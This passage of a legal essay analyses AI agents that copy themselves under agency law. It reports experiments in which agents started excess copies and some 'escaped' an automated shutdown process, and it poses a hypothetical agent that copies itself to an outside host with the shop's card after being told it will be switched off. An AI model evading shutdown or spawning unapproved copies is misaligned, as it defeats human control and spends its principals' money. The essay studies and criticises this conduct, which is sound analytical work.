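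### Case 2

Several facts support implied authority for the three copies that the agent started when traffic rose. The copies served the goal the staff had set and stayed in an account the shop controlled, and the staff could shut them down at any time. The shop had set no limit on them, and running three copies for a few hours probably costs little compared with losing the website during a busy period.

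However, it matters what the copies did. An extra copy of the AI agent does not necessarily help a website's servers handle more visitors. If the agent answers customers' questions itself, or is falling behind on fixing faults, making more copies could be sensible. If the website only needed another server, copying the agent was neither necessary nor incidental to the task, and a reasonable manager would have rented the server instead.

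If the copies did work that the extra traffic had created, the agent probably had implied authority to make them. That authority would likely end soon after the traffic returned to normal, because the copies would no longer be needed. If the copies did nothing useful and a simple check would have shown this, the agent probably had no authority to make them, even though the staff had never forbidden it. A rule that requires "explicit" approval might exclude implied authority altogether.

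### Whether copying is too serious to imply

Some acts are so serious for the principal that a reasonable agent would not assume permission. The Restatement's commentary on section 2.02 identifies three kinds: crimes and torts (wrongs for which the injured person can sue); acts that offer the principal no prospect of economic gain, such as gifts; and lawful acts with major legal consequences separate from the transaction the principal asked for.

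In a Restatement illustration that Open Casebook adapts, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign an ordinary purchase agreement. But if the seller bullied Paul at school and the agreement sends any claims about the bullying to arbitration, Adam has no authority to sign it, because nobody would expect an instruction to buy books to include giving up an unrelated right to a trial. In a similar 2018 case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, a court held that a lawyer hired for tax and estate planning had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form.

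Starting a temporary copy in the shop's own account is more like calling in an extra worker for the afternoon. Copying becomes more serious if the copy can spend money or read customers' records, and even more serious if it runs somewhere the staff cannot reach. A reasonable manager would want specific permission before moving the shop's business to a stranger's computer, even if she thought it would help.

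A rule requiring approval for copies could itself make copying a serious act. Once a statute penalizes unapproved copies, a manager should be slower to assume her employer wants one. The reasoning risks becoming circular, because the copy is illegal only if nobody authorized it, but a court that presumes principals do not authorize illegal acts might find it unauthorized because it is illegal. A court could avoid this by first deciding what the instructions would have meant without the rule, then treating the penalty as one reason among others for the agent to check.

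### Emergencies

An emergency can extend an agent's authority. Under the older Restatement (Second) of Agency, an agent who meets an unforeseen situation and cannot practicably contact the principal may do what she reasonably believes is necessary to prevent a substantial loss. A related doctrine, agency of necessity, can apply even if the authority cannot be inferred from any prior permission. In the 1874 English case *Great Northern Railway v. Swaffield*, nobody collected a horse from a station, so the railway put it in a stable. The court held that the owner had to pay for its keep.

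These rules would seldom add much for AI agents, which can send a message in seconds, but they could matter if traffic surged at 3 a.m. and no staff replied. A few cheap copies that the staff could delete in the morning would be easier to justify than an expensive or irreversible step. The emergency would not help the agent in Case 3 unless it involved something the staff had not considered when they set the limit, and they probably had considered heavy traffic.

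### What agents did when nobody mentioned copies

Air and colleagues distinguish an AI system's capability to replicate from its propensity, meaning whether it tries to. In 2025, researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory studied propensity by giving agents jobs in which copying could help, without mentioning copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) reports an experiment with heavy load. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second experiment. Its figures for heavy load are identical to those in the earlier report, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

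Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of computers managed together, and could use the commands for starting more instances of itself. In the heavy-load experiment, the researchers told it to watch its request queue and response time, and to take "appropriate measures" if either became unhealthy. They tested 18 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, and ran ten trials for each of the 21 resulting variants.

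All but three of the variants started a copy at least once. The researchers had decided that three running instances were enough to fix the problem and counted anything above that as overuse. Fourteen variants exceeded three instances at least once. Qwen-2.5-72B did so in every trial and added 6.6 copies on average, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 added exactly two each time.

In the second experiment, the researchers told the agent to keep its service continuously available while an automatic process kept shutting down the agent's instances to reclaim resources. Adding instances to the same group worked only briefly, because the process removed those too. An agent could "escape" by setting up a separate group that the process did not target, and seven of the 21 variants did this at least once.

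The table gives the number of trials, out of ten, in which six of the models behaved in each way.

| Model | Heavy load: started a copy | Heavy load: overuse | Shutdowns: overuse | Shutdowns: escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without extended reasoning) | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
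| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Some of the overuse figures for the shutdown experiment are doubtful. Qwen-2.5-72B scored zero, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a log in which the model repeatedly requested nine instances. That report, a February 2026 update from the same laboratory, covers newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for other risks, but its copying results are for the same older models. Those models all date from May 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not describe the agents that businesses use now.

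In the heavy-load experiments, the agent was itself the service that handled requests, so more instances meant more capacity, and Zhang and colleagues describe replication in this setting as a legitimate solution. A human operator with the same instructions would almost certainly have thought the first one or two copies were wanted. Much of the self-replication the researchers recorded would therefore count as authorized under agency law.

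The extra copies are harder to judge, because nobody told the agents that three instances were enough. In one published log, an agent went from one instance to two, waited 30 seconds, saw no improvement and went to three. A careful operator would do the same, and might reasonably go to four if the measurements were slow to update. Asking for ten immediately would be harder to defend. In another log, Qwen3-8B looked up the wrong name and raised an unrelated service to five instances and then ten, which no one could have thought the users wanted.

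The researchers also repeated the heavy-load test on four models with an added rule that the agent was "not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources". Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying entirely, and o4-mini copied in two trials instead of nine. Qwen3-32B, without extended reasoning, still copied in nine. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped copying entirely, but their own table shows Claude Sonnet 4 copying in all ten trials. That model scored well on their measure of risk because it never ran more than three instances. But each of those ten trials would look like Case 3 to a court, since starting another instance uses the cluster's resources.

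The agents have some excuse, because the researchers deliberately made the prohibition so broad that it conflicted with the task. A human operator would probably have asked which instruction mattered more. When the researchers also threatened the agent with shutdown if it failed, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. Zhang and colleagues see a concerning tendency in this, but a difference of one trial is too small to show much.

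It is less clear what a reasonable person would have done in the shutdown experiment. The instructions required continuous service "despite these ongoing reductions", which seems to authorize some response, and the researchers scored an escape as completing the task. But they had also told the agent that resources were short across the cluster. A human operator would probably have realized that whoever ran the cluster wanted fewer instances, and would have checked whether her instructions overrode this. An agent that put its copies beyond the process's reach without asking would struggle to show that it reasonably believed its principal wanted them there.

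### Whether software can reasonably believe anything

So far, the analysis has assumed a human manager in the AI agent's place. This avoids the open question of whether software has beliefs in any sense a court would accept, which matters because actual authority requires the agent to believe something.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, addressed a similar problem in a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that current AI systems do not have intentions as people do, so rules that depend on an actor's state of mind could let people avoid liability by using software. They propose objective standards instead, which either ascribe intentions to the software or judge whether the people using it acted reasonably. In their view, replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

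An objective standard for copying would replace the agent's belief with what a reasonable person in its position would have understood. This would be a modest change, because section 2.02 already uses a reasonable-person test to interpret most instructions. Ayres and Balkin want to stop people from escaping liability, but in copying cases an objective test might help the defendant. A shop accused of running unapproved copies could show approval without proving anything about the software's state of mind.

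The objective test also leaves out the agent's own understanding of what the principal wants. A human manager who knows that the owner would object has no authority, even if a reasonable person would have seen no problem. An AI agent's logs might sometimes provide evidence of its understanding. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing responsibility for AI systems, proposes using a system's internal risk assessments as evidence in negligence cases. Similarly, if an agent wrote "the staff would probably not approve this" just before it started a copy, a court could treat the note as a sign that the instructions did not cover the copy. However, the written reasoning of AI models is not always a reliable guide to why they act, and developers might keep fewer logs if courts used them this way.

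*Acting with AI* argues against objective standards because most judges and juries lack the expertise in machine learning to decide whether an AI system's output was reasonable. It would instead examine whether the developer had built in specific safeguards, such as a check on the user's limits before the agent acts. The objection about expertise is serious in a case about a medical diagnosis, but weaker in a dispute about what "keep the website running" meant, because judges regularly interpret instructions.

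Desai and Riedl doubt the need for such a standard. They cite Ayres and Balkin's essay among warnings about dangerous AI agents, and think that existing engineering and law, with steady improvements in how developers train models, can manage most of the risk. They also worry that treating software like a human representative helps people who want to claim it is conscious. An objective standard does not depend on that claim, but a court would have to word its decision carefully.

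It is also uncertain who the reasonable person should be. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) leaves open whether to measure an algorithm against a reasonable human or a "reasonable robot". A human operator might check a busy website every few minutes, while software can check it every second, so starting copies on old information is harder to excuse in software. Kolt notes that agency law's standard of care suggests expecting more from AI agents built for a particular field than from general-purpose ones. On that view, an agent sold for managing websites should be able to identify when an extra copy will help. Kolt fears that the higher standard could discourage the best-resourced developers from building specialized agents, leaving the work to companies that would make less reliable ones.

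A reasonable human with the same information as the AI agent is probably the better standard for an approval rule. The rule is about what people approved, so the meaning of their words should not change when a more capable model reads them.

### Deciding the scope in advance

Many of these disputes would disappear if users wrote down what an AI agent could decide for itself. The *Implementation Opinions* on AI agents, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued on May 8, 2026, and Geopolitechs has translated, offer one way to do so. Point 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that require the user's authorization and decisions the agent may make by itself. Users should keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and agents should not exceed what users have authorized.

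The policy has limited legal force because, in China, "opinions" of this kind guide officials and companies but are not statutes or formal regulations. Point 6 calls for defining the three tiers but doesn't specify which decisions belong in each, and it sets no penalty for an agent that exceeds its authority. Another point calls for faster research into policies and regulations, which suggests that the government expects binding rules to come later. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official listed unauthorized actions among the risks that AI agents had brought and described the document as a measure for carrying out the government's wider AI strategy. A court would probably not treat a copy as unlawful merely because it was inconsistent with Point 6.

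The three tiers could still work well as a private set of instructions. The lighting shop could let only its staff decide whether to copy the agent outside the shop's own cloud account. Inside the account, the agent could start one or two copies by itself when the website is busy, provided that it reports them and shuts them down afterwards, but would have to ask before running more than two. The agent in Case 2 would then have express authority for two of its three copies and would have to ask about the third. This would also strengthen the shop's position under a rule requiring explicit approval, although a regulator might still object that the staff had approved a type of copy in advance without reviewing the individual copies.

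## Whether a copy is a subagent

A limit on the number of copies is of little use unless it is clear whom the limit binds. In Case 6, the shop's staff told the original agent to start two copies, and one of those started another. Whether the copy that did so could use the original's permission depends on what a copy is under agency law.

Existing scholarship gives courts little help. Srinivasan (2026) observes that recent work applying agency law to AI still models one principal directing one agent. Kolt (2026) is a partial exception. He counts delegation to subagents among the enduring problems of agency, and asks when an AI agent should have authority to appoint a subagent and whether the subagent should report to the human principal or only to the AI agent that created it.

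### Three ways to classify a copy

A court could treat the original and its copies as one agent working in several places, and would then not need to decide whether one copy is responsible for another. The closest comparison is a company with two offices, because the law counts the work of either office as the company's own. The copies would share the original's authority and its limits, and an instruction to any of them would bind them all.

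Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow home internet connection, and ask whether the household now has one agent or eighteen. They would group AI systems by shared goals, because a penalty deters only if it falls on whatever is pursuing the goal. By that test, all eighteen could be one agent. The test may suit rules meant to deter AI systems directly, but it is a poor way to decide how many approvals are needed, because a thousand copies with the same goal still cost far more to run than one.

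Alternatively, each copy could be a second agent of the same principal, like a second manager hired by the shop's owner. The owner gives her authority and orders, and the first manager does not answer for her mistakes. This can be true even if the first manager picked her. lawx.in's *Section 194 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872* gives the example of a solicitor whose client tells him to sell an estate and employ an auctioneer. The solicitor chooses the auctioneer, but the auctioneer is the client's agent. Two agents of one principal also may not need to consult each other. Under the Maine Legislature's *Coagents and successor agents*, people who hold the same power of attorney (a document that lets them act for someone else) may each act independently unless the document provides otherwise.

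Finally, the copy could be a subagent. Section 3.15 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The subagent is an agent of both, but the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

That responsibility means little for software, which cannot pay for its copies' mistakes. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, instead consider the human principal's liability. A business that carelessly chooses an unsuitable AI agent may be liable for negligent selection. Once that agent starts choosing others, they think a claim for negligent supervision is more likely. The shop could therefore be liable for failing to supervise copies it did not choose.

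Whether a copy is a second agent or a subagent often makes little difference to outsiders. lawwire.in's *Sub-agents* sets out the Indian rule that a properly appointed subagent binds the principal just as an original agent would. In California, under section 2351 of the Civil Code, the original agent is not responsible to third parties for a lawfully appointed subagent. A cloud host with an unpaid bill would seek payment from the shop.

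### The rule against delegation

An agent generally cannot hand the principal's work to someone else without permission. Lawyers often state this rule in Latin as *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate." An English court stated it in *De Bussche v. Alt* (1878), and TheNigeriaLawyer reports that Nigeria's Supreme Court later quoted the passage. The rule also covers officials with statutory powers, although the Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* explains that it does not apply if the statute indicates otherwise.

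Under section 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. The principal may give that authority expressly, or the task may imply it. India's Contract Act similarly allows a subagent if trade custom permits one or the nature of the work requires one.

Suppose the owner of a flat asks an estate agent to sell it. The estate agent can probably hire a photographer, because photographs are an ordinary part of selling a flat and the photographer makes no decisions about the sale. But the estate agent probably can't hand the whole sale to a colleague at another firm without asking the owner, who picked this estate agent to judge buyers and negotiate with them, and may never have heard of the colleague.

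In 1975 an English firm, John McCann & Co, lost its commission for roughly this reason. It was the sole agent for a flat owned by a Mr. Pow. According to the case summary *McCann v Pow*, the firm took the photographs, wrote the description and advertised the flat itself, but it also sent the description to a second firm. A buyer heard about the flat from that second firm and told Pow that he had come privately, so Pow assumed he owed no commission.

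McCann claimed the commission anyway, arguing that the second firm was its subagent. isurv's *John McCann & Co v Pow* explains that the Court of Appeal held that an estate agent has no implied authority to appoint a subagent, because the position involves discretion and trust. The court also rejected an argument that the second firm's role was confined to routine tasks.

Some countries start from a different rule. Alburo Law Offices, a Philippine firm, describes *Escueta v. Lim*, in which a father authorized his daughter to sell some properties and she appointed a substitute to do it. The father tried to undo the sale because he had never authorized a substitute. The court refused because he had not forbidden one, but his daughter remained responsible for what the substitute did. Under a rule like this, the staff's silence in Case 6 might help the copy.

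By analogy, whether an AI agent needs specific permission to delegate should depend on the work it delegates. A helper that only resizes product pictures is like the photographer. A full copy that answers customers and changes the website is more like the colleague, and a court would want some sign that the shop had agreed to the delegation.

### Case 6 and later generations

Under all three views, the original has the same express authority to start two copies. The views differ only on what the copies may do next.

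If the original and its copies are one agent, that agent had permission to start two copies and has done so. A third exceeds the instruction, whichever copy started it. If the copies are subagents, the one that started the third copy needed authority to appoint a subagent of its own, and the instruction did not give it that authority.

The result could be different if each copy is a second agent of the shop. A copy that receives the original's prompt may treat the instruction to start two copies as its own. It would then start two more, and so would each of those. Whether this happens depends largely on what the original passed on. As Arbel and colleagues point out, an agent can copy its weights alone, its weights and system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. A copy with the full conversation could find in it that the original had already carried out the instruction, while a copy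 with only the prompt might have no information showing that it was a copy.

The table shows how many copies would be approved if "start two copies" were the only permission. In the chain, each agent starts one copy, as in Palisade's trial across four machines, so there are three copies after three generations. In the branching pattern, each agent starts two, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. The figures for second agents apply if every copy may start two copies of its own, and those for subagents apply if no copy may appoint another.

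| What a copy is | Case 6 (3 copies) | Chain (3 copies) | Branching (14 copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A second agent of the shop | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| A subagent | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The three views give different results for the chain. A single agent may start its second copy from any machine, but a subagent cannot use any permission the original left unused. The branching pattern would produce 2,046 copies after ten generations, and all of them would be permitted if each copy were treated as a second agent with a fresh instruction.

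The third copy in Case 6 was therefore probably unauthorized. Staff who ask for two copies want two, and no reasonable manager would think that "two" meant 2,046. The mistake is more excusable in a copy that wasn't told the original had finished the job, but it came from how the original briefed the copy. If a human manager forwarded the owner's order to two assistants without mentioning that she had already dealt with it, their misunderstanding would be her fault and wouldn't show that the owner wanted more.

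Two changes to the facts could reverse this conclusion. If one of the two copies had crashed and the other replaced it, the shop would still have two running, which is probably what the staff wanted. A sudden need for a third could also give the copy implied authority to start one, if its work included deciding how to meet such a need. This is because the staff asked for two copies but did not forbid more, as they did in Case 3.

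### When the original's authority ends

Suppose the staff shut down the original after a busy weekend and forget about the copies. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's actual authority ends when the agent has notice that the principal has revoked it. It also ends if the agent ceases to exist (unless another law provides otherwise), or if circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree to the agent acting on its behalf.

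If the copies and the original are one agent, it still exists while any copy is running, so shutting down the original does not necessarily end the agent's authority. If the copies are second agents of the shop, they have authority of their own, and the staff would normally have to revoke it separately. If they are subagents, they probably lose their authority when the original does. In India, *Section 210 in The Indian Contract Act, 1872* (Indian Kanoon) ends the authority of every subagent an agent has appointed when the agent's own authority ends, subject to the Act's other rules on termination.

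The Indian rule makes sense if the staff have decided to end the whole project. It works badly if the original crashes and the staff wanted the copies as backups, because the copies would lose their authority just when the shop needed them. A better comparison would be a successor agent. Maine's statute lets a principal name someone to take over, with the same authority, if the first agent dies or resigns.

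It is also unclear when notice to the original takes effect for its copies. If the staff tell the original to stop all copying, then on the one-agent view that message would end every copy's authority, even if some copies never received it. If the copies are separate agents, a copy might reasonably believe it still had permission until the message arrived.

A copy can also keep running after its authority ends. Desai and Riedl quote a Restatement comment that a principal's right of control presupposes the capacity, throughout the relationship, to assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and revoke its authority. A copy that the shop cannot find or contact fits none of the three classifications well.

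### Trust, numbers and control

The court in *McCann v Pow* was protecting the seller's choice of a firm with the right skills. That concern is much weaker for an exact copy, which has the same abilities as the original and, if it received the whole conversation, the same information. Gabison and Xian note that an AI agent can behave differently across trials even with an identical prompt, but the shop would run much the same risk by restarting the original. The concern applies again if the agent installs a different model, because the shop would then be relying on a model it did not choose.

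Exact copies give the shop more reason to worry about how many there are, what they cost and whether it can stop them. An AI agent can quickly add many copies, each of which may run up a bill and start more, whereas an estate agent who brings in a colleague adds one person to the sale. Section 3.15 requires authority for each appointment but sets no limit on the total. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's warning that AI agents "may end up like space junk" if there is no way to identify them and turn them off.

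Subagency is probably the most useful of the three classifications for an approval rule, because it requires a court to look for permission at every step. But a court should also treat a number in the shop's instructions as a limit on all the copies combined. Otherwise, an agent with permission to delegate could exceed what the shop approved through its copies.

### Passing on limited permissions

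*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording such permissions in a digital credential that a user issues to a particular AI agent. The credential identifies the agent, links it to the user, and lists what the agent may do and within what limits. The design builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that already let people give a calendar application access to their appointments without sharing a password. A website could check the credential before accepting an order, and two agents could check each other's credentials before working together.

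If the credential names one running instance, a copy needs its own, and whoever issues it has to decide what the copy may do. If every copy can reuse the credential, a cloud host could tell that the shop had authorized the agent, but not how many copies the shop had agreed to.

Arbel and colleagues would let an AI system pass on part of its authority. They propose a new kind of company that AI systems run and identifiable people own. The owners would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to the systems under it. Each action would be traceable to the owners, but the manager would largely decide how many copies to make. They expect the manager to be careful because a badly chosen subordinate could waste the company's money. That is a prediction about how AI systems will respond to incentives, and a shop with a small budget might prefer a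 fixed limit on copies.

Blycha and colleagues address copying more directly. In their registration system, each copy gets its own entry under the agent that made it, and its permissions are capped. Further limits apply to the copies as a group and to how fast the group can grow. Revoking the original's authority would also revoke every copy's, and a copy would have to shut down once it finished its task. They plan to compare combinations of these controls in a simulation.

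The lighting shop could use such a system to limit the original and all its descendants to two copies in total. The copy in Case 6 then couldn't register a third, and any service that checks the register would refuse to deal with it. The third copy could still run on a host that doesn't check.

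## Apparent authority and what outsiders were led to believe

A cloud host that rents a server to an AI agent usually sees an order and a payment, but can't read the agent's instructions. Merchants had the same problem with human agents long before software. A wholesaler who takes an order from a shop's manager can't know what the owner told her in private. Courts responded with the doctrine of apparent authority, which can bind a principal to an act it never wanted.

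### Belief, reasonableness and source

Section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement defines apparent authority as a power to affect a principal's legal relations with third parties. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal and that belief is traceable to the principal's own manifestations. The section covers "an agent or other actor", so a person who was never the principal's agent can have this power too.

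The wholesaler must actually believe that the manager has authority to place the order. If the owner has told the wholesaler by phone that the manager may no longer place orders, she has no apparent authority, however official her order form looks. The belief must also be reasonable. Most wholesalers would reasonably accept a lighting shop's order for 200 bulbs, but an order for 200 motorcycles should prompt them to call the owner.

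The source of the outsider's belief causes the most trouble. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, says that apparent agency can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Without this limit, a stranger could tell the wholesaler he was buying for the shop and leave the owner with the bill. The owner could not prevent this, because he would have played no part in the deception.

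A principal can make a manifestation without speaking to the third party. DeMott's *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* describes a problem that the drafters of the first Restatement debated in 1928. A grocer appoints a general manager but privately forbids him to buy sugar, and the manager orders sugar from a supplier who doesn't know about the ban. The drafters disagreed about whether the grocer had to pay. Under the current Restatement, putting someone in a position that customarily carries certain powers is itself a manifestation, so the grocer would probably be liable. Oliver Wendell Holmes made a similar point in 1891, when he wrote that if a principal employs an agent, "the public understand him to have given the agent certain powers" (quoted in Barnes 2021).

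This reasoning is harder to apply to AI agents because the public has no settled idea of what powers they have. Most suppliers know roughly what a grocery manager may buy. A cloud host has much less reason to assume that an AI agent looking after a website may open accounts with new companies, and even less reason to assume that it may move itself to one of them.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11, it continues until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. An owner who dismisses his manager should therefore tell the wholesaler.

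### Estoppel and inherent agency power

Estoppel covers some cases in which the principal made no manifestation. Under section 2.05, a person may be liable if he carelessly or intentionally caused the third party's mistaken belief, or if he knew of the belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The third party must also have changed its position to its detriment. Apparent authority under section 2.03 has no such requirement, although the Ninth Circuit's instruction does require harmful reliance. Suppose the host agrees to rent out a server for a year at $200 a month and discovers the problem after one month. Under apparent authority, it could try to hold the shop to the whole $2,400 contract, but under estoppel it would probably recover only what it had lost by relying on the order.

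Inherent agency power was an older category for cases that fit neither doctrine. *The Proposed Abolition of Inherent Agency Authority by the Restatement (Third)* (Crespi, 2005) lists the English case *Watteau v. Fenwick* among the best known. The owners of a beerhouse had forbidden their manager to buy cigars, but he bought them on credit from a seller who thought he owned the business. The owners had to pay, even though the seller had never heard of them and so could not have believed the manager acted for them. The second Restatement attributed such results to a power that came "solely from the agency relation". The third dropped the category, partly because it could make a principal liable to someone who knew the agent had no authority. DeMott also objects that the category gave no reason for imposing liability. A narrower rule in section 2.06 of the third Restatement now covers hidden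 principals like the beerhouse owners.

### The host's claim in Case 4

In Case 4, the shop's staff told the AI agent they were going to switch it off, and it copied itself to an outside host, using the shop's payment details. The host now has an unpaid bill, or a payment that the shop wants back. The doubts about whether software can be an agent in law also apply to whether it can have apparent authority. If a court set those doubts aside, the result would depend on what the shop had done before the purchase.

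The host's claim is strongest if the shop was already a customer. Suppose the shop opened the account two years ago, gave the agent a login that could order servers, and paid for six servers that the agent ordered. The host would have good reason to think the shop had authorized the seventh order too, because the shop had set up the account and login and paid for the earlier orders. The staff's message to the agent doesn't affect the host's claim, because the host never saw it. The shop would probably have to pay until it closed the account or told the host to stop taking orders.

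A new host has a weaker claim. If the agent opened the account and typed in the shop's name and address, those details are the agent's own assertions. A valid card number shows only that the card exists, since a thief could have entered it. The host would need to connect its belief in the agent's authority to something the shop did, most plausibly giving the agent the card. A business that gives an employee a company card expects merchants to accept it, and a court might think the same of a business that gives its card details to software for paying website costs.

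The argument is much weaker if the agent found the card number in a staff member's inbox, because the shop never gave the agent the card to use. The host could still try estoppel, arguing that the shop carelessly left its payment details where the agent could read them. The host would have to show that this carelessness caused it to believe the agent had authority, and that a reasonable host would have believed the same.

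Odd circumstances could defeat the host's claim even against an existing customer. An order for one more server looks routine, but a host should be more suspicious if the order comes with a request to hide the server from the shop's other users, or a note saying that the customer's staff are about to shut the software down. A host that noticed such signs and accepted the order anyway would struggle to show that it reasonably believed the order was authorized.

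None of this gives the agent actual authority. When staff announce that they will switch off an agent, they show that they want it to stop, and no reasonable agent would take the announcement as permission to continue somewhere else. Under section 8.09, an agent must act only within its actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. A human manager who had rented the server would have broken that duty even if the shop had to pay the host, and the AI agent's copy is just as unauthorized.

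### Who pays and who approved

When an agent goes beyond its instructions, the loss usually falls on either the principal or the outsider who dealt with the agent. Apparent authority puts the loss on the principal if the principal created the misleading appearance. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, argues that agency law both allows people to act through agents and prevents them from escaping the consequences of that choice. The shop chose to use an AI agent and gave it a login, so it is somewhat fair to make the shop pay a host that trusted the login.

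An approval rule, by contrast, is meant to keep people in control of whether AI systems multiply, and a host's mistaken belief doesn't show that anyone exercised that control. If appearances counted as approval, an agent could make its copies lawful by writing convincing orders and choosing hosts that knew little about the shop. Two identical copies started a minute apart could also differ in status because only one host had heard about the planned shutdown.

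The host believed that the agent could rent a server for the shop. It usually would not have known what the agent planned to run there, so it had no belief about copying that a court could protect. Apparent authority therefore helps decide who pays for the server, but it is a poor test of whether a human approved the copy.

The shop's lawyers might still point out that the Ninth Circuit's instruction makes the principal liable "just as if" it had authorized the act. They could argue that if the law treats the shop as having authorized the order when the host sends a bill, it should do the same when a regulator asks about approval. Two Supreme Court cases also show that the doctrine has spread well beyond unpaid bills.

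### Apparent authority outside contract law

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) did the most to extend apparent authority into public regulation. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit whose safety codes many governments have written into law. In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Unlike the device sold by the dominant firm, McDonnell & Miller, it included a time delay. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant code. In 1971, he and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay met the code.

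The chairman then wrote the answer to his own inquiry. An ASME employee signed it without checking and sent it out on the society's stationery. The letter in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers. Hydrolevel sued under the antitrust laws, which allow a successful plaintiff to collect three times its losses.

ASME argued that it should be liable only if it had ratified the scheme or if its agents had meant to benefit it. The Court held that apparent authority was enough, because the letter did its damage through ASME's reputation. The society was also the only party that could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse. The majority warned that under a ratification rule, ASME could avoid liability by making sure it stayed ignorant of what its agents did.

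Three justices dissented. Justice Powell regarded triple damages as punishment, and he wrote that courts did not impose punitive damages on a principal merely because its agent had seemed to be authorized. The majority replied that triple damages also compensate victims and deter future violations.

*Hydrolevel* expanded who was liable for the scheme, but it did not make the scheme lawful. The same reasoning could help a regulator hold a shop responsible for a copy that nobody there had approved, but it gives the shop no defense. Powell's objection would be stronger if the approval rule imposed only a fine, because a fine does not compensate anyone.

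The U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990) is more useful to the shop's lawyers because in that case an appearance of permission could make an act lawful. On July 26, 1985, Gail Fischer told Chicago police that Edward Rodriguez had beaten her. She took them to what she called "our" apartment, unlocked it with her key and let them in. The officers had no warrant. They found cocaine and arrested Rodriguez, who was asleep. Fischer had moved out almost a month earlier and had no authority to let the police in.

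The Court held that the entry would still be valid if the police had reasonably believed she had that authority, and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether they had. Justice Scalia's reasoning depended on the wording of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable" searches. The amendment does not guarantee that the police will search only with consent, so a reasonable mistake about consent need not violate it. Scalia contrasted this with a defendant's rights at trial, which a court could not treat as given up merely because someone reasonably believed the defendant had given them up.

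Justice Marshall, dissenting with two colleagues, thought only real consent counted, and that Fischer's mistaken claim did not reduce Rodriguez's expectation of privacy. He relied on *Stoner v. California*, a 1964 case in which a hotel clerk let the police into a guest's room. The Court rejected that search and warned against "unrealistic doctrines of 'apparent authority'". The majority in *Rodriguez* thought the phrase might condemn only unrealistic uses of the doctrine.

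A ban on unapproved copying more closely resembles *Hydrolevel*, at least when the defendant is the shop. The police in *Rodriguez* had to judge someone else's permission as outsiders, but the shop knows, or can find out, what its own staff told the agent, so it can't claim that appearances misled it. The wording of the proposals also supports this comparison, because a rule against copying "without explicit human approval" makes the approval itself the condition, much like the trial rights Scalia set apart, and doesn't excuse reasonable mistakes about it.

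*Rodriguez* would be a better guide if a statute also penalized hosts for running unapproved copies. A host, like the police at the apartment door, has to decide whether to believe someone who claims to have permission. A legislature could excuse hosts that made reasonable checks, and courts could then use Scalia's test of whether the facts available at the time would have satisfied a reasonably cautious person. The excuse would protect the host, but the shop still would not have approved the copy.

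### Chatbots that companies hold out to the public

ASME lent its reputation to human volunteers, and many businesses now put AI systems in a similar position by letting them answer customers. According to Mik, DeMott thinks apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when someone holds out a tool in this way, even though the tool is not legally an agent. Apparent authority would then protect a customer who cannot see a chatbot's instructions if the chatbot departs from them.

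Mik doubts that the doctrine of apparent authority is needed for AI systems. If an AI system is a tool, the business that uses it is already liable, whatever authority the tool seemed to have. She also questions whether customers have the belief that the doctrine requires. To believe that an agent is authorized, a customer must see the agent and its principal as separate parties, and Mik doubts that anyone using a shopping bot on Amazon's website would distinguish the bot from Amazon.

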